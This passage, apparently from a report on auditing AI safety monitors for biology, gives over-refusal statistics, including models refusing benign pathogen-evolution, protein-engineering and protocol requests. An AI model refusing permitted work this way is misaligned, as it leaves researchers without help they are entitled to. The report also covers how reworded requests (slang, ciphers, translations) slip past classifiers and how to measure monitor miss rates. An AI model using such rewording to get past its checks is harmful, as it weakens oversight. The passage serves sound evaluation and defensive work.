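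BioTIER divides biology finely enough to show where a model's errors fall. Its 398 restricted prompts cover 17 catastrophic-risk themes and 12 dual-use ones, with 5 to 32 prompts in each. The permitted set has 144 prompts in 24 themes, ten of them close to the boundary. SecureBio ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models.

The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4% of the restricted prompts. It usually answered only 14 of them, but six of those came from a single theme of 12 prompts, so its miss rate was 50% on that theme and about 2% on everything else. Marshall and colleagues call the theme CA-1 and, for safety reasons, don't say what it covers. No model did better on it, and 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 prompts.

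Over-refusal also varied by theme. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of the 60 permitted prompts close to the boundary (38%), including five of the six on how pathogens evolve. It also refused 10 of the 84 plainly harmless prompts (12%), including half of those on protein engineering.

Even this test can miss over-refusal on particular kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7% of BioTIER's permitted prompts but refused 76.6% of the benign requests in Weidener and colleagues' test, run the same month. BioTIER's permitted prompts tend to be short conceptual questions, while the requests in the other test are for detailed design protocols. A company selling to protein engineers would get a misleadingly good result from BioTIER alone.

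The models that refused restricted prompts most often were closed, meaning users can reach them only through the developer's service. The best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, refused 47.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%. However, Google's closed Gemini 2.5 models refused only about 9% to 12%, so a closed model isn't necessarily cautious. SecureBio argues that strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open models are freely available. A refusal provides less protection if the user can get the answer elsewhere, although BioTIER doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

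Newer open models do better. In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave results for 13 of them on the same 542 prompts. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the restricted prompts, and Reflection's own model, Beam, refused 64.6%. Every model answered at least 97% of the permitted prompts. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.3% in this test, 14 points more than in SecureBio's. Reflection used different settings and grader models, including GPT-OSS-120B itself, so Beam's score can't be compared directly with SecureBio's score for Claude.

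### Rewording and recall on answered requests

An auditor should reword both the harmful and the harmless requests, because a classifier can learn to treat a style as harmful or harmless. SORRY-Bench has 20 ways of changing a request, including slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments, translations and ciphers. It applies them only to potentially harmful requests, so the auditor has to apply them to the harmless ones. Ren and colleagues alter both kinds, making five changes to each image of an instruction, such as rotating it or changing the language.

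Someone also has to check that the rewording preserves the meaning. When Zhang and Ren used a language model to paraphrase the Reddit posts in their study, the detector's recall fell from 96% to 70%. But one of the two paraphrases they published omits several sentences of the original post, so lost content may explain part of the fall.

The next step is to run each harmful request several times on the protected model with the monitor switched off, and keep the ones the model answers. The monitor's recall on these requests shows how much protection it adds, as in Karne's study. Gemma answered 12 of Karne's 647 blunt requests, so a developer would need about 16,000 similar ones to get 300 that it answers. About 570 indirectly worded requests would be enough.

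### How many tests a category needs

Suppose a monitor catches all n harmful requests in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 tests and no misses, the upper bound is about 1%. One miss in 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

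Testing every category this thoroughly would take 13,200 tests for SORRY-Bench's 44 categories and 724,800 for the 2,416 subcategories in HaloGuard's 29 harm policies, counting the harmless ones near each boundary. For the harmless subcategories, the same calculation bounds the false positive rate.

Even 13,200 tests don't give 95% confidence in all 44 categories at once. If every category had a true miss rate of 1%, about two would pass by luck. Reaching 95% confidence for the whole set takes about 675 tests per category, or 29,700 in total.

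The bound also requires independent tests, and rewordings of one request aren't independent. SORRY-Bench has ten requests per category and 20 rewordings of each, which makes 210 tests per category. If results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, those 210 tests give only as much information as about 19 independent ones.

The same arithmetic works for refusals. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) gave models tasks based on real laboratory protocols, and Claude Opus 5 refused none of 1,490. If the attempts were independent, its refusal rate on such tasks is probably below 0.2%. Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106, or 7.1%. The bound for Opus 5 applies only to tasks like these, and the conflicting results for Opus 4.7 show how much refusal rates can depend on the type of biology task.

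Rates this low can be smaller than the grading error rate. SecureBio's three grading models agreed on about 96% of the answers they judged. If graders wrongly marked 1% of refusals as answers, a perfect monitor would appear to have a miss rate of 1%. A person should therefore check every apparent miss and a sample of the apparent successes.

### Pooling related subcategories

A developer who can't run 300 tests per subcategory can pool results from related subcategories. Ten subcategories with 30 tests each give 300 tests, and if there are no misses, their average miss rate is probably below 1%. But each subcategory has only 30 tests, so its own miss rate could be as high as 9.5%.

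Testing HaloGuard by its 29 harm policies would take 8,700 tests, about 1% of the number needed to test each subcategory separately. But each policy has about 83 subcategories, so most subcategories would get only three or four tests. If the monitor missed half of the requests in one subcategory, the policy's miss rate would rise by only 0.6 percentage points, and three or four tests would have a 6% to 13% chance of showing no misses in that subcategory.

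Pooling can hide a high miss rate. On BioTIER, Sonnet 4.6's miss rate is about 3.5% across all the restricted prompts but 50% on CA-1. Pooling makes most sense for subcategories that share a policy, training data and a style of request, because they are likely to fail together.

A small test can reveal a large gap. If a model answers all 12 prompts in a theme, its true miss rate on similar requests is probably at least 78%. A practical compromise is to run about ten prompts in every subcategory, then several hundred wherever a miss appears or a single miss could be catastrophic.

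### Split, merge, redraw or retrain

Splitting or merging categories changes their granularity, and redrawing a category's boundary changes its scope. Retraining changes what the monitor or model has learned without changing the written boundary.

| Error pattern | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests on one subject, however they are worded | The policy covers the subject | Redraw the boundary |
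| Refuses harmless requests only when they contain alarming words | Those words appeared mainly in harmful training examples | Retrain with matched harmless examples |
| Catches blunt harmful requests but misses indirect ones | The training data had too few styles | Retrain on rewordings of both harmful and harmless requests |
| Misses one subcategory in every wording | The policy omits it, or the training data has too few examples | Redraw if the policy omits it, otherwise retrain |
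| One action is too strict for part of a category and too lenient for another part | The parts differ in likelihood or severity of harm | Split, if the monitor can tell them apart |
| Confuses two labels that lead to the same action | The distinction has no practical use at runtime | Merge the runtime labels |
| Does well on old tests but badly on new traffic | The training data doesn't resemble the traffic | Retrain on labelled examples from the traffic |
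| Flags more harmful and more harmless requests in every category | Someone lowered the threshold, or the scores shifted | Reset the threshold |
| Gives the same score to honest and malicious users who send identical text | The text doesn't show who is asking | Verify users |

The easiest way to tell a policy problem from a training problem is to give the disputed requests and the written policy to a few people who didn't write it. If they would also block the requests, the policy needs changing. If they would allow them, the monitor hasn't learned the policy. If they disagree with each other, the developer should clarify the wording before paying for more training data.

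Only Anthropic can properly do this check for Sonnet 4.6's refusals of questions about pathogen evolution. The same goes for CA-1. Since almost every developer's models fail on it, the theme may be missing from their policies, in which case more training on the existing categories wouldn't help much.

After making a change, the developer should repeat the whole audit with some new requests, because the monitor may have improved only on the examples that revealed the problem.

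### What developers should publish

Outsiders can't judge a narrower category from a fall in refusals alone. They also need the miss rate, which Anthropic didn't give for its biology update. The most useful evidence would be results from the old and new versions on the same requests.

Suppose both versions judge the same 1,000 harmful requests, and the old one misses 20 while the new one misses 30. If each version had judged different requests, the difference could easily be chance. But suppose the new version misses 15 requests that the old one caught and catches only five that the old one missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. Developers should publish the number of changed verdicts in each direction as well as the two totals.

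For each category they change, they should also publish:

- the old and new policy wording, with dates and any change of threshold or action
- the number of harmful requests tested and missed, by subcategory where this is safe
- recall on the requests that the protected model would answer
- the share of all harmless requests blocked, including those the policy covers, with separate figures for the people most affected, such as biologists
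- who or what graded the answers, and how often people agreed with the grades

A reason code with each refusal would help too. *GlobeBench* could trace nearly all its refusals to cyber restrictions because the error message mentioned "violative cyber content". *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* got a refusal code with no reason and couldn't investigate further.

Publishing the harmful test requests would help attackers and let developers train on the test. SecureBio gives BioTIER only to developers and vetted researchers, and it holds back some prompts to detect that kind of training. A developer could let an outside group like SecureBio run the old and new versions on prompts the developer has never seen. The group could then publish the counts without revealing which dangerous requests get through.
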